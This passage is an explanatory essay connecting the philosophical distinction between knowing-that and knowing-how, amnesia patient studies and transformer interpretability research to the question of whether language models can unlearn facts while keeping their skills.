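# Can neural networks lose factual knowledge and keep their skills?

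## What do "knowing that" and "knowing how" mean for a neural network?

Philosophers distinguish knowing-that from knowing-how. Knowing-that is knowledge of facts that someone could state, such as the year an organisation began. Knowing-how is the ability to carry out a task, such as swimming, translating a letter or multiplying two numbers. A large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, acquires something like both in the same training. Its developers sometimes want it to lose private or dangerous facts but still reason and write as well as before. Whether this is possible depends on whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated inside a network. Philosophers debated a version of this question long before language models existed.

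### Ryle's distinction and the regress

The modern form of the distinction comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), an address to the Aristotelian Society. Ryle argued against the doctrine that doing something intelligently means considering a true proposition about how to do it and then acting on that proposition. In his counterexample, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim there is. The weak player memorises them all and can recite any of them on demand, but still plays badly, either because the right maxim doesn't come to mind at the right moment or because the player can't see how to apply it.

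The regress argument generalises this. Suppose an act counts as intelligent only if an intelligent act of considering a proposition comes before it. Considering propositions is itself something people do well or badly (the weak chess player does it badly), so that act would need another before it, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle took another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it and still doesn't see. Adding more premises of this sort doesn't help, because the pupil is missing the ability to infer rather than any information.

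Ryle also argued that knowing-that presupposes knowing-how, because it takes skill to discover a fact and to have it in any useful sense afterwards. Someone who has memorised a list of road distances may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. But if they can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley, they have only what Ryle called "museum-possession" of the distance, not "workshop-possession".

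### The intellectualist reply, and the opposite view

Ryle's position was the standard one for a long time. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view, intellectualism, which holds that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the case for intellectualism, which starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true when she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same construction, so it should be true when she knows, about some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim.

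Intellectualists respond to the regress argument by denying that people have to contemplate a fact in order to use it. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because they know this opens the door, without formulating that thought. If knowledge of a fact can guide action directly, there is no regress. A Rylean can fall back on the weaker premise that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Stanley replies that using Ryle's know-how would then require further know-how, so either both views face a regress or neither does.

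The chess player is a harder case for intellectualists to explain. In the encyclopedia's parallel case, an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes this, and it's true, but the pupil still can't swim. Many intellectualists reply that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong way, and that know-how requires grasping it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this notion obscure or suspect that it reintroduces ability under another name. Carlotta Pavese makes it more specific by comparing it to computer programs. On her account, representing a task practically means breaking it down into operations that the system can already execute. In 2017, Stanley and Williamson moved to the view that a skill is a disposition to know, which lets a skilled person acquire the facts needed in each new situation. Brandt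 (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, doubts that the two camps are as far apart as most people assume, and criticizes Stanley and Williamson for never giving a clear account of what knowledge-how is.

Piccinini and Hetherington reverse intellectualism in *Knowing That as Knowing How*. They hold that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how: knowing how to represent the fact, ground that representation in the fact itself, store traces of it and let it guide action. Hetherington calls the general position practicalism.

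These views lead to different expectations about a network that loses facts. If skill consists of facts, removing the facts should remove the skill. If Ryle is right, a network could lose many facts and keep its abilities, but the idea of a network that keeps its facts without having any skills makes little sense. For a practicalist, every lost fact is a lost ability, so the remaining question is whether a network can lose an ability as narrow as producing one date and keep one as broad as arithmetic.

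The intellectualist prediction is weaker than it looks, though, because a fact that the swimmer grasps "practically" isn't the sort of fact found in an encyclopedia. Suppose a network forgot every statable fact about some task and still performed it perfectly. A sophisticated intellectualist could reply that the practical knowledge had survived, and no experiment on the network would show otherwise. But experiments can refute the cruder claim that skill consists of statable facts, and that is the claim that matters to a developer who wants to delete such facts.

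### What there is inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training sets these weights, and they determine what the network computes from any given input. Anything a model can recall or do without help from its prompt comes from its weights.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses general text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation a little more likely. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that uses chosen data, such as examples of helpful answers. It usually adjusts the same weights, so it can disturb what the model learned earlier.

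Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into short pieces and keeps a list of numbers at each piece's position. The lists pass through a stack of layers with two main kinds of parts. An attention head moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head can carry information from the word "France" to the last position, where the model produces the next word. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare the stream to the table in a jury room where a new panel arrives every morning, reads some of the notes that earlier panels left, and adds its own.

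Nothing in a neural network looks like a list of sentences. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) contrasts these networks with older expert systems such as Cyc, whose programmers wrote statements into a knowledge base that the program consulted as it ran. Someone could make such a system forget that Paris is the capital of France by deleting a line, but a neural network has no such line to delete. The network may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs fit the rule, or it may have what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, which requires more than conformity but less than a written-out rule.

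"Knowing that" and "knowing how" have to be defined by what a neural network does when someone tests it. "Knowing that" can't mean that the network contains a particular sentence.

### Long multiplication as an example

Take 47 × 8, done the way schools teach it.

| Step | What happens | Stored fact or procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 8 = 56 | Stored fact |
| 2 | Write 6, carry 5 | Procedure |
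| 3 | 4 × 8 = 32 | Stored fact |
| 4 | Add the carried 5 to get 37 | Procedure, with the help of a stored fact (2 + 5 = 7) |
| 5 | Write 37 in front of the 6: 376 | Procedure |

Suppose damage corrupts one entry in the times table that a person or network has memorized, so that 7 × 8 now comes out as 54. When multiplying 47 by 8, the person or network still follows the procedure correctly, writing 4, carrying 5 and adding 5 to 32 to get 374. The answer is wrong only because the memorized fact is wrong. With a printed times table, the same person or network would get 376.

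Now suppose that the table is intact but the damage affects carrying. The calculator correctly retrieves 56 and 32, writes the 6, fails to carry the 5, puts 32 in front and answers 326. A printed table would not help, because the calculator already has every fact in it.

The line between stored facts and procedure is not perfectly sharp, because one can sometimes substitute for the other. Someone who has forgotten 7 × 8 can add up seven eights, and someone who has met 47 × 8 often enough may remember 376 without calculating it. The steps sorted in the table come from a written method, and a network may use a different one. Queloz and Beckmann stress that a language model may carry out one task through several alternative, partly overlapping combinations of pathways, none of which is indispensable.

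### Turning the distinction into tests

In a closed-book test, the model must answer from what its weights store. "What is 7 × 8?" is a closed-book question, and so is "What year was this organisation founded?" if no document in the prompt gives the answer. An open-book test supplies the needed facts in the prompt, so the model only has to show that it can use them.

Tests of skill also need cases the model can't have memorised. There are only 720 products of a two-digit number and a digit from 2 to 9, and a model could have seen them all in pretraining. With seven-digit numbers there are 72 million, so a high score on a random sample of those is much harder to explain by recall.

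Neither kind of test measures only what it is meant to measure. A model has to read a closed-book question and answer it in the right form, so a model that had lost the ability to follow questions would fail even if it kept all its facts. As Ryle's example of road distances suggests, a model may also complete a familiar sentence correctly but fail when a question needs the same fact in another form. A careful tester therefore asks for each fact in several wordings and adds a question or two that requires a small inference. Open-book tests require reading as well as the skill being tested.

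Comparing results across tests is more informative than any single score. A model that fails the closed-book test but passes the open-book test can no longer recall the facts but has kept the skill. If it fails both, either it has lost the skill or the damage was general. Testing it on an unrelated task, such as summarising a news story, helps to distinguish these two cases.

### Stating a method and carrying it out

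A written procedure such as "Multiply the units first, write down the last digit, carry the rest" is a set of facts about how to do a task. Someone can know these facts and still lack the ability, like Ryle's weak chess player, who has all the written procedures but can't play well. Ryle also gives an example of the converse, a clever cook who has never considered any general proposition about cooking.

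Language models can be in the chess player's position. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to execute it.

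*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) measured only how well models carry out a procedure. Each prompt gave two numbers and a complete list of steps, so the models did not have to recall or work out a method. Every step was a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on earlier results. Across 15 models, the average share of correct first answers was 63 percent for lists of 5 steps and 20 percent for lists of 95. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, average accuracy dropped by a further 23.85 percentage points.

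A model can be good at arithmetic and still score 20 percent on lists of 95 steps. If it got each step right 98.3 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would finish the list without an error only about one time in five. Errors at that rate can't explain the 63 percent on lists of five steps, however, and Panda and colleagues found that many failures were missing answers, premature answers or calculations that stopped short. Part of what the models lacked was the ability to keep going and keep track. Having the whole procedure in front of them wasn't enough for the 15 models in the study to follow it reliably. All 15 were openly downloadable, the largest being Kimi-K2.5, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

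Tools complicate this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the usual remedy for the knowing-doing gap is to have the model write its algorithm as a program and let an ordinary interpreter run it. The model then only has to provide the written procedure. A model that would answer 326 on its own might get 376 this way, so a claim that a model has lost a skill means little without a list of the tools the model had.

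People who can explain a method can usually also apply it, and teachers often rely on this. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is risky to infer the same of language models, because separate mechanisms may underlie explaining a method and applying it. If they are right, a tester has to check separately for the facts a task draws on, the ability to state the procedure in writing, and the ability to carry it out.

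### Dissociation, removal and suppression

A dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. The calculator that answers 374, but 376 when given a printed table, shows a dissociation because its facts are damaged and its procedure is intact. A dissociation is double when other damage does the reverse, as in the calculator that answers 326. Double dissociations are stronger evidence that two abilities are separate, because a single one might only mean that the impaired ability is more fragile and would fail first under any damage. The best-known human cases of dissociation are patients with amnesia who can't retain new facts but still improve at new motor skills.

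Researchers damage neural networks on purpose through unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it should perform as well as before. In the multiplication example, the forget set might be the eight times table, and the retain set might be all other arithmetic, including long multiplication with a printed table.

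A model can fail on its forget set because the information has been removed from its weights, or because it has been suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but hard to reach. A formal definition of removal must specify how much effort at recovery the information has to withstand. A network in which 7 × 8 = 56 was only suppressed could answer 374 as reliably as one from which the fact had been removed, and both would get the same score on an ordinary closed-book test.

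## What do patients who keep skills but lose facts show?

Most of what scientists know about losing facts and keeping skills comes from people with amnesia. Anterograde amnesia is difficulty retaining anything new after an injury, and retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before it. Nearly all the famous experiments concern the anterograde kind, so they are an imperfect guide to unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge a model already has.

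### H.M. and the mirror

In 1953 a surgeon treated a 27-year-old American with severe epilepsy, whom researchers called H.M., by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes. These included much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. H.M.'s seizures became much rarer, but from then on he forgot almost everything that happened to him. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, reported that after six months in a job he couldn't describe the workplace, the work or the route there. His intelligence was intact. He scored 104 on an IQ test before the operation and 118 nine years after it, when he scored only 64 on the companion memory test.

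In 1960 the psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a star by drawing a line between its two outlines. He could see the star and his hand only in a mirror, so he had to move in the opposite direction from the one that looked right. His errors fell steadily over three days and 30 attempts, according to Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory*, although each day he did not remember doing the task before.

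Milner reported no results from healthy people, so nobody could tell whether H.M. had learned at a normal rate. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues later made the comparison in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (1993). Their patients, who had either amnesia or Alzheimer's disease, remembered little about the sessions but learned mirror tracing as well as the controls. They also matched the controls on a new pattern, so they hadn't just memorised the movements for one shape. H.M. still had the skill nearly a year later.

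De Brigard points out in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems* (2019) that his results on other tasks were more mixed than most textbooks suggest. The table below combines De Brigard's account with figures from Milner and colleagues.

| Task | H.M. | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping targets in a set order | Slower, but improved about as much as controls | Improved |
| Keeping a stylus on a rotating target | Stopped improving in session 4, at half the controls' level | Reached their best by session 7 |
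| Tracking with both hands at once | Improved erratically and never reached the top level | Close to the maximum by session 7 |
| Finding the way through a maze with 28 choices | No improvement in 215 attempts | Learned it in fewer than 25 |
| Naming fragmentary drawings again after an hour | 48% fewer errors than the first time | 78% fewer errors on average |

H.M.'s failure on the maze makes sense, because solving it requires remembering a sequence of turns. In 1965, Suzanne Corkin gave him a different maze, which he had to trace by touch. Over 80 attempts, he got faster but made no fewer errors. In the same sessions and with the same apparatus, he got better at moving the stylus but did not learn where to turn.

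H.M.'s results with the rotating target are harder to explain, because following it looks like a pure motor skill. One possible explanation is that his cerebellum, which coordinates movement, had shrunk, a known side effect of his epilepsy medication. De Brigard doubts that the medication accounts for his results, partly because H.M. was sometimes as quick as healthy people. But Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 other people with amnesia and 66 controls on this kind of task, and all 28 learned it normally. De Brigard objects that only three of the 28 had damage to the hippocampus on both sides. That objection doesn't apply to Boswell, a patient whom Tranel and colleagues studied in detail. He had damage to both temporal lobes and one of the most severe impairments ever reported in learning facts of all kinds, yet he acquired and retained motor skills normally. Boswell may therefore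 be a better example of the dissociation than H.M., the most famous one.

### Mirror reading and weather forecasting

Mirror drawing depends mostly on hand-eye coordination, and language models do nothing very similar. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) tested reading instead, in a study described in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*. Four of the eight patients had amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome (a brain disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking), three from electroconvulsive therapy, and one from a brain injury. The patients and six controls read aloud from cards that showed three nouns in mirror writing, on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later.

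Half of the cards were repeated and the rest appeared only once. A reader can get faster on a repeated card by remembering what it says, but can get faster on new cards only by becoming better at reading mirror writing. Everyone got faster on both kinds of card, but improved more on the repeated ones. The patients improved as much as the controls on the new cards. Cohen and Squire likened the result to the old distinction between knowing how and knowing that, and concluded that this distinction "is honored by the nervous system".

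This was a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation, researchers needed people with the opposite problem, and they found them using a card game called the weather prediction task. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes how a player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, in one of 14 combinations, and forecasts rain or sunshine for an imaginary city. One card goes with rain 75 percent of the time, and another with sunshine 75 percent of the time. The other two are less reliable, at 57 percent. After each forecast, the player finds out what the weather was.

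Remembering individual trials doesn't help much with this. A player who forecasts whatever happened the last time the same card appeared will make the worse forecast 25 percent of the time with the strong rain card and 43 percent of the time with a weak card. Building up a feel for the cards over many trials works better. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients did this at the same rate as controls for about the first 50 trials, going from 50 percent correct, which is guessing, to about 65 percent. After that the controls did better, perhaps because they had begun to remember useful facts about the cards.

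Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, then gave the task to people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and habit. The amnesic patients again learned to forecast but remembered the session very poorly, while the patients with Parkinson's remembered the session but did not learn to forecast. This is probably the most cited double dissociation between remembering facts and acquiring a skill.

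This result has not held up especially well, because researchers are no longer sure that the task measures a skill in the intended sense. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults were impaired on it too, and that success seemed to depend on explicit processes such as testing hypotheses. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Role of the Basal Ganglia in Category Learning*, fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the forecasts and found that patients with Parkinson's approached the task differently from healthy people. A patient could therefore fail by choosing a poor strategy rather than by lacking a system for learning habits. The result for people with amnesia is also fragile. De Brigard cites an experiment in which lengthening the delay before feedback from one second to eight impaired their learning.

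Brain damage can also impair one skill and spare another. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) tested patients with Huntington's disease, which also damages the striatum, on two tasks that amnesic patients perform normally. The Huntington's patients had trouble with this kind of forecasting but could learn the rules behind strings of letters without being told them. A researcher who damages a language model and finds one skill intact should therefore be cautious about concluding that its other skills survived.

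### New learning and old knowledge

In all of these experiments, the patients were learning something new. They resemble a language model that can still improve at a task through fine-tuning but can no longer learn facts from it. A developer who wants a model to forget something instead wants it to lose some of the facts it has already learned while keeping its other facts and its skills.

H.M. kept most of the facts he had learned before his operation, but he lost memories of events from that period. Researchers' estimates of this loss grew over time. In 1968 Milner and colleagues thought that only the last year or two before surgery was missing. Testing in the 1980s extended the gap to 11 years. By 2002, according to De Brigard, researchers could find only two specific episodes that H.M. remembered from his early life, a first cigarette and a plane ride. But he still had his vocabulary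 and general knowledge, and he recognised people who had been famous before 1953 about as well as controls did. Because he still knew most of what he had learned at school, his case can't show whether skills survive without such knowledge.

Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome come closer, because many of them lose memories going back years or decades. *Disorders of memory* quotes Sergei Korsakoff, who wrote in 1889 that these patients "reason about everything perfectly well" and could play chess or cards. But someone who can play chess must still have the rules in some form, and the passage doesn't establish which facts the chess players had lost.

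A better test examines both the skill and the related facts in someone who was an expert before the damage. Gregory and colleagues did this in *Declarative memory and skill-related knowledge* (2016) with L.S.J., a professional artist who developed severe amnesia after encephalitis. She lost much of her earlier general knowledge and her ability to remember new events. But her skills and the facts about them largely survived, and she could still answer many questions about how to do the things she had been skilled at.

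One possible explanation for this is that a skill and the facts about it depend on each other, as an intellectualist would expect. Another is that L.S.J. had used those facts so often over the years that they had become harder to destroy than facts she had used only occasionally. In either case, facts about faraway capitals may be easy to unlearn without affecting a skill, but a written procedure for the skill may be much harder to remove on its own.

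### The instructions H.M. needed

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), Jason Stanley, one of the philosophers who revived intellectualism, and the neurologist John Krakauer raise a different objection to the mirror experiment. H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task, so he had them while he was drawing, even though he forgot them afterwards. On their view, a skill combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", which means smoother and less variable movement. H.M. gained acuity, and the experimenter supplied the knowledge. They argue that nobody would call a tennis player skilled if someone had to explain what a racket and a backhand are before every match.

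Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park on an amnesic patient called D.A., which De Brigard describes. Roy and Park built strange tools out of a children's construction toy. Each tool did one job on one object, such as moving a plastic wheel down a path, and nobody could guess the job by looking. D.A. and six controls watched a video, saw a demonstration and practised until they could use each tool. During practice D.A. was as fast as the controls. After a short distraction, the controls could demonstrate the tools with almost 80 percent accuracy, while D.A. could hardly demonstrate them.

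But in the last of three sessions, the experimenter placed the object in the right position before handing over the tool, and D.A. did as well as the controls without spoken instructions. De Brigard takes this to count against Stanley and Krakauer, because D.A. showed no matching recovery on most tests of memory for facts about the tools. Ordinary knowledge of facts doesn't seem to have guided D.A.'s hands. The result also shows that a person can fail a test completely and succeed once the cue changes.

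In language-model terms, H.M. was taking an open-book test, because someone gave him the instructions again every morning. He carried out the procedure a little better each day. The instructions were always the same, so they can't explain the improvement. Something else had changed in H.M. and lasted overnight. Stanley and Krakauer accept this but deny that what changed should be called skill.

The objection matters more for how people describe the result than for whether it's real. It is accurate to say that H.M. could get better at drawing in a mirror when someone told him each time what to do, but too strong to say that he could learn to do it without remembering anything about it. Similarly, a model that keeps its performance only when its prompt includes the steps might be all that a developer wants, but it would not show that the ability is independent of the facts.

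H.M. could also retain instructions to some extent. When Milner and colleagues trained him on a shortened touch maze, they asked him at the start of each session what the stylus was for. Before his 81st attempt he thought it was for writing, but before his 91st he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes.

### From memory systems to kinds of knowledge

Several philosophers have used the patient studies against intellectualism. De Brigard names Wallis, Devitt, Glick and Brown, and reconstructs their shared argument. On this argument, knowing-that depends only on declarative memory, which people can report, and knowing-how depends only on procedural memory, which shows in performance. Brain damage shows that these two systems are independent, so knowing-how can't be a kind of knowing-that.

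De Brigard rejects both the claim that the systems are independent and the claim that they line up with the two kinds of knowledge. One reason is that people with amnesia learn more facts than the standard account allows. In a 2004 experiment, H.M. picked the famous name from a pair 88 percent of the time for people who became famous after his operation, and he could give precise details about 12 of them. Skotko et al. (2004) found that he could learn new facts, at least temporarily, when he could tie them to something he already knew. Three people known as Beth, Jon and Kate suffered hippocampal damage as children and have very poor memory for events, yet all three completed school. Another reason is that the hippocampus is active while healthy people learn some sequences of movements, which would be unexpected if it served only declarative memory.

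Devitt and Glick have replied in defense of the argument. Devitt thinks the psychologists' distinction is close enough to the everyday one for philosophical purposes. Glick points to the many cases in which people exercise a skill although there is reason to doubt that they know any relevant facts. Stanley and Krakauer answer that a person can know a fact without being able to put it into words, so a patient who can't report anything may still know something. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights a left-handed opponent, but can demonstrate it and say "this is how".

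The patients can't settle that dispute. For facts that someone could state, though, De Brigard's evidence shows that amnesia damages memory of events, such as what happened this morning or who came to visit, more completely than it damages general knowledge, such as what Beth, Jon and Kate learned at school. The facts a developer might want to remove from a language model are more like general knowledge. The human evidence that skills can be cleanly separated from that kind of knowledge is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can be separated from memory of events.

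### How one system can produce a dissociation

A single dissociation can appear even when nothing in a system is specialised. Suppose a network gets each step of any task right 99 percent of the time, and random damage lowers this to 95 percent. Recalling a fact takes one step, so the score on facts falls from 99 percent to 95. A procedure of 20 steps fails if any step does, so its score falls from 82 percent to 36. The damage affected every step equally, but the skill test was more sensitive to it, so someone looking only at the scores might report that the damage had destroyed a skill and spared the facts.

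The reverse can also happen. If a test pairs obscure facts that the network has only just learned with a skill it has practised millions of times, any damage is likely to erase the facts first.

*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* suggests that people with amnesia may have a single learning system that learns too slowly. If each exposure closes half of the remaining gap to complete mastery for a healthy person, but only one twentieth for a patient, then after one exposure the healthy person is at 50 percent and the patient at 5, which looks like profound amnesia on a memory test. After 60 exposures, the healthy person is at almost 100 percent and the patient at 95. People usually experience an event once but practise a skill many times, so a patient with one slow system would seem to have lost memory for events but kept the ability to learn skills. Shanks and colleagues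 have fitted data from complex tasks by giving simulated patients a lower learning rate than simulated controls.

A double dissociation is harder to explain with a single system, but a single system can produce one. A learner with the highest possible learning rate relies entirely on the latest outcome. This learner can retain a fact after one exposure, but in the weather game would make the better forecast for a weak card only 57 percent of the time, because the last outcome is often misleading. A learner who moves one twentieth of the way toward each outcome retains little from one exposure, but averages over many trials and would eventually make the better forecast about 80 percent of the time. The two learners differ only in their learning rate, so the pattern of scores in the 1996 experiment doesn't, on its own, require two systems. This doesn't show that Parkinson's disease raises anyone's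 learning rate.

### Plaut's damaged network

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut showed something similar in an actual neural network. The network converted a written word into its meaning, and then the meaning into a pronunciation. One set of connections turned the spelling into a rough pattern of numbers representing the meaning, and a separate loop of "clean-up" units pulled that pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Some of the words were concrete, with many features of meaning, and others were abstract, with few.

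When Plaut damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, the network had more trouble with abstract words than concrete ones. When he severely damaged the clean-up loop, it had more trouble with concrete words. Every word used both sets of connections, but concrete words depended more on the loop because they had richer meanings, which the loop could make more use of. Some people with brain injuries show the first pattern, and at least one has shown the second. The network produced both patterns without separate modules for concrete and abstract words, which a neuropsychologist might well have inferred from such patients.

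Plaut also made many lesions of the same size in the same place, varying only the random choice of connections to cut. Their effects differed considerably, so a researcher who examined just one damaged copy could find a dissociation due more to chance than to how the network worked. Research on brain injury has often relied on single patients, and Plaut's result suggests this is risky.

Double dissociations still show that there are two kinds of damage with opposite effects, and that may be enough for unlearning. A developer only needs a change to the weights that reliably removes the chosen facts and leaves the skills alone. Plaut's network suggests that such changes could exist even in a network without separate modules. A successful change therefore wouldn't show that the network stores facts and skills separately.

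### Controls for a study of an artificial network

Experimenters have far more freedom with networks than with patients. After H.M. died, researchers found that about half of his hippocampal tissue had survived the operation and that he had previously unknown damage in the frontal lobe. Someone who alters a network can know exactly which weights changed and by how much, and can start again from an undamaged copy as often as they like. This makes four controls practical.

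The first is to match the difficulty of the fact test and the skill test. Similar scores before the damage help, but scores that start equal can still fall at different rates, as the 20-step procedure illustrates. It is safer to damage copies of the network by increasing amounts and measure how fast each score falls. If the fact score falls first whatever the damage, then a lower fact score after unlearning is not evidence that the unlearning was precise.

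That check needs random damage, which also provides a baseline for the unlearning method. A researcher can make, say, 100 copies of the model and randomly change each one, matching the number of weights the method changes and the size of those changes. If a fair number of the copies also lose facts and keep skills, the method's result is nothing special. Changes of the same size can harm a model by very different amounts, so a stricter comparison keeps only the copies whose general performance falls as much as it does under the method. The comparison needs many copies instead of one because Plaut's lesions varied in their effects.

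A study also needs to show the reverse loss, in which a different change to the same model impairs the skill but leaves the facts in place, as measured by the same tests. With patients, this usually means comparing different people with different diseases. Milner and colleagues compared H.M. with K.M., a man who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. K.M. made only one mistake in picking out 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier, but was poor at a card-sorting task that required him to keep changing the rule. H.M. sorted the cards well but failed to pick out the faces. Researchers can apply the two kinds of damage to identical copies of a network, so differences between individuals don't complicate the comparison.

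Finally, the researcher has to test for suppression. One way is to change the cue, as Roy and Park did when they put the object in the right place for D.A. Another is to teach the material again and see whether the patient learns it faster than he would if nothing remained. H.M. took 155 attempts to learn a very short maze, and he always made at least one mistake on his first attempt after a break. But he needed far fewer attempts to relearn it, even after six days, so something must have remained. The fragmentary drawings also left a trace. He made 21 errors the first time he saw them and 11 an hour later, though he did not remember having taken the test.

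## Where does a language model hold facts, and does it hold skills elsewhere?

Different brain injuries can destroy different abilities because those abilities depend, at least partly, on different parts of the brain. If a language model also kept its facts and skills in separate parts, a developer could erase the facts without touching the skills. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained network compute, have traced both facts and skills through transformers. Their early results suggested that facts were fairly easy to find.

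### How a transformer recalls one fact

A language model that has learned who owns Beats Music completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced completions like this through GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) and found that the models recall the fact in three steps.

The first step happens at the end of the subject's name. A position in a transformer can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "Music" is the first place where the full name is available. There, the early and middle MLP layers add a lot of information about the company, whether or not the sentence needs it. The researchers converted the numbers at that position into a ranked list of words. For the subject "Joe Montana", the top words included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". In the middle and upper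 layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers lowered it by less than 30 percent.

Next, the words "is owned by" influence the last position, because they determine which attribute to retrieve. Attention heads in the upper layers then retrieve it from the subject's position. Geva and colleagues worked out this order by preventing the last position from drawing on other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, while blocking the name lowered it by up to 60 percent, with the greatest effect in later layers.

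The attention heads pick out an answer that is not already prominent. Before they acted, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the candidate words at the subject's position. In 68 percent of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention layer then added an update whose top-ranked word was the right one.

Attention heads store some facts themselves as well as looking up facts stored in MLP layers, so storage and lookup are not cleanly divided between the two. In 30 percent of the cases where attention retrieved GPT-2's answer, and 39 percent of those in GPT-J, the weights of some head already linked the subject to the attribute. Some heads held hundreds of such links.

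The balance between MLP and attention layers also varies between designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but reports that models based on Alibaba's Qwen concentrate facts more in attention layers. Clearing the MLP layers would therefore leave some facts in all of these models, and perhaps most of the facts in some models.

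### MLP layers as key-value memories

An earlier paper explains how an MLP layer could store anything at all. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's calculation as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers at one position, K is a table of keys and V is a table of values, with one value for each key. The layer compares x with every key. The function f sets negative matches to zero, and the other matches become coefficients. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. For example, one key might match text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value would make "while" more likely as the next word.

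The researchers tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 keys, a graduate student read the 25 training passages that matched it best and found at least one recognisable pattern. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television programmes.

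A layer combines the values of many keys rather than looking up one fact under one key. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) adds that stored associations link directions, which are patterns across many neurons, rather than single neurons. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), models of storage that assign facts to individual neurons make poor use of a layer's capacity.

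A little algebra shows what it means for facts to share weights. Suppose a table of weights W stores two facts, with keys k₁ and k₂ of length 1 and values v₁ and v₂:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ plus a fraction of v₂ equal to the overlap between the two keys. If the overlap is 0.1, v₁ + 0.1v₂ is usually close enough to v₁ to produce the right word. Almost every weight in W contributes to both facts, so deleting individual weights would damage both. But subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from W would remove the first fact and leave the second intact. Two facts that share all their weights can therefore still be separated if someone can find the right direction to subtract.

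### What causal tracing measures

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third uses the same noise but restores one intermediate result from the first run, at one position and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that result carried information needed to produce the answer.

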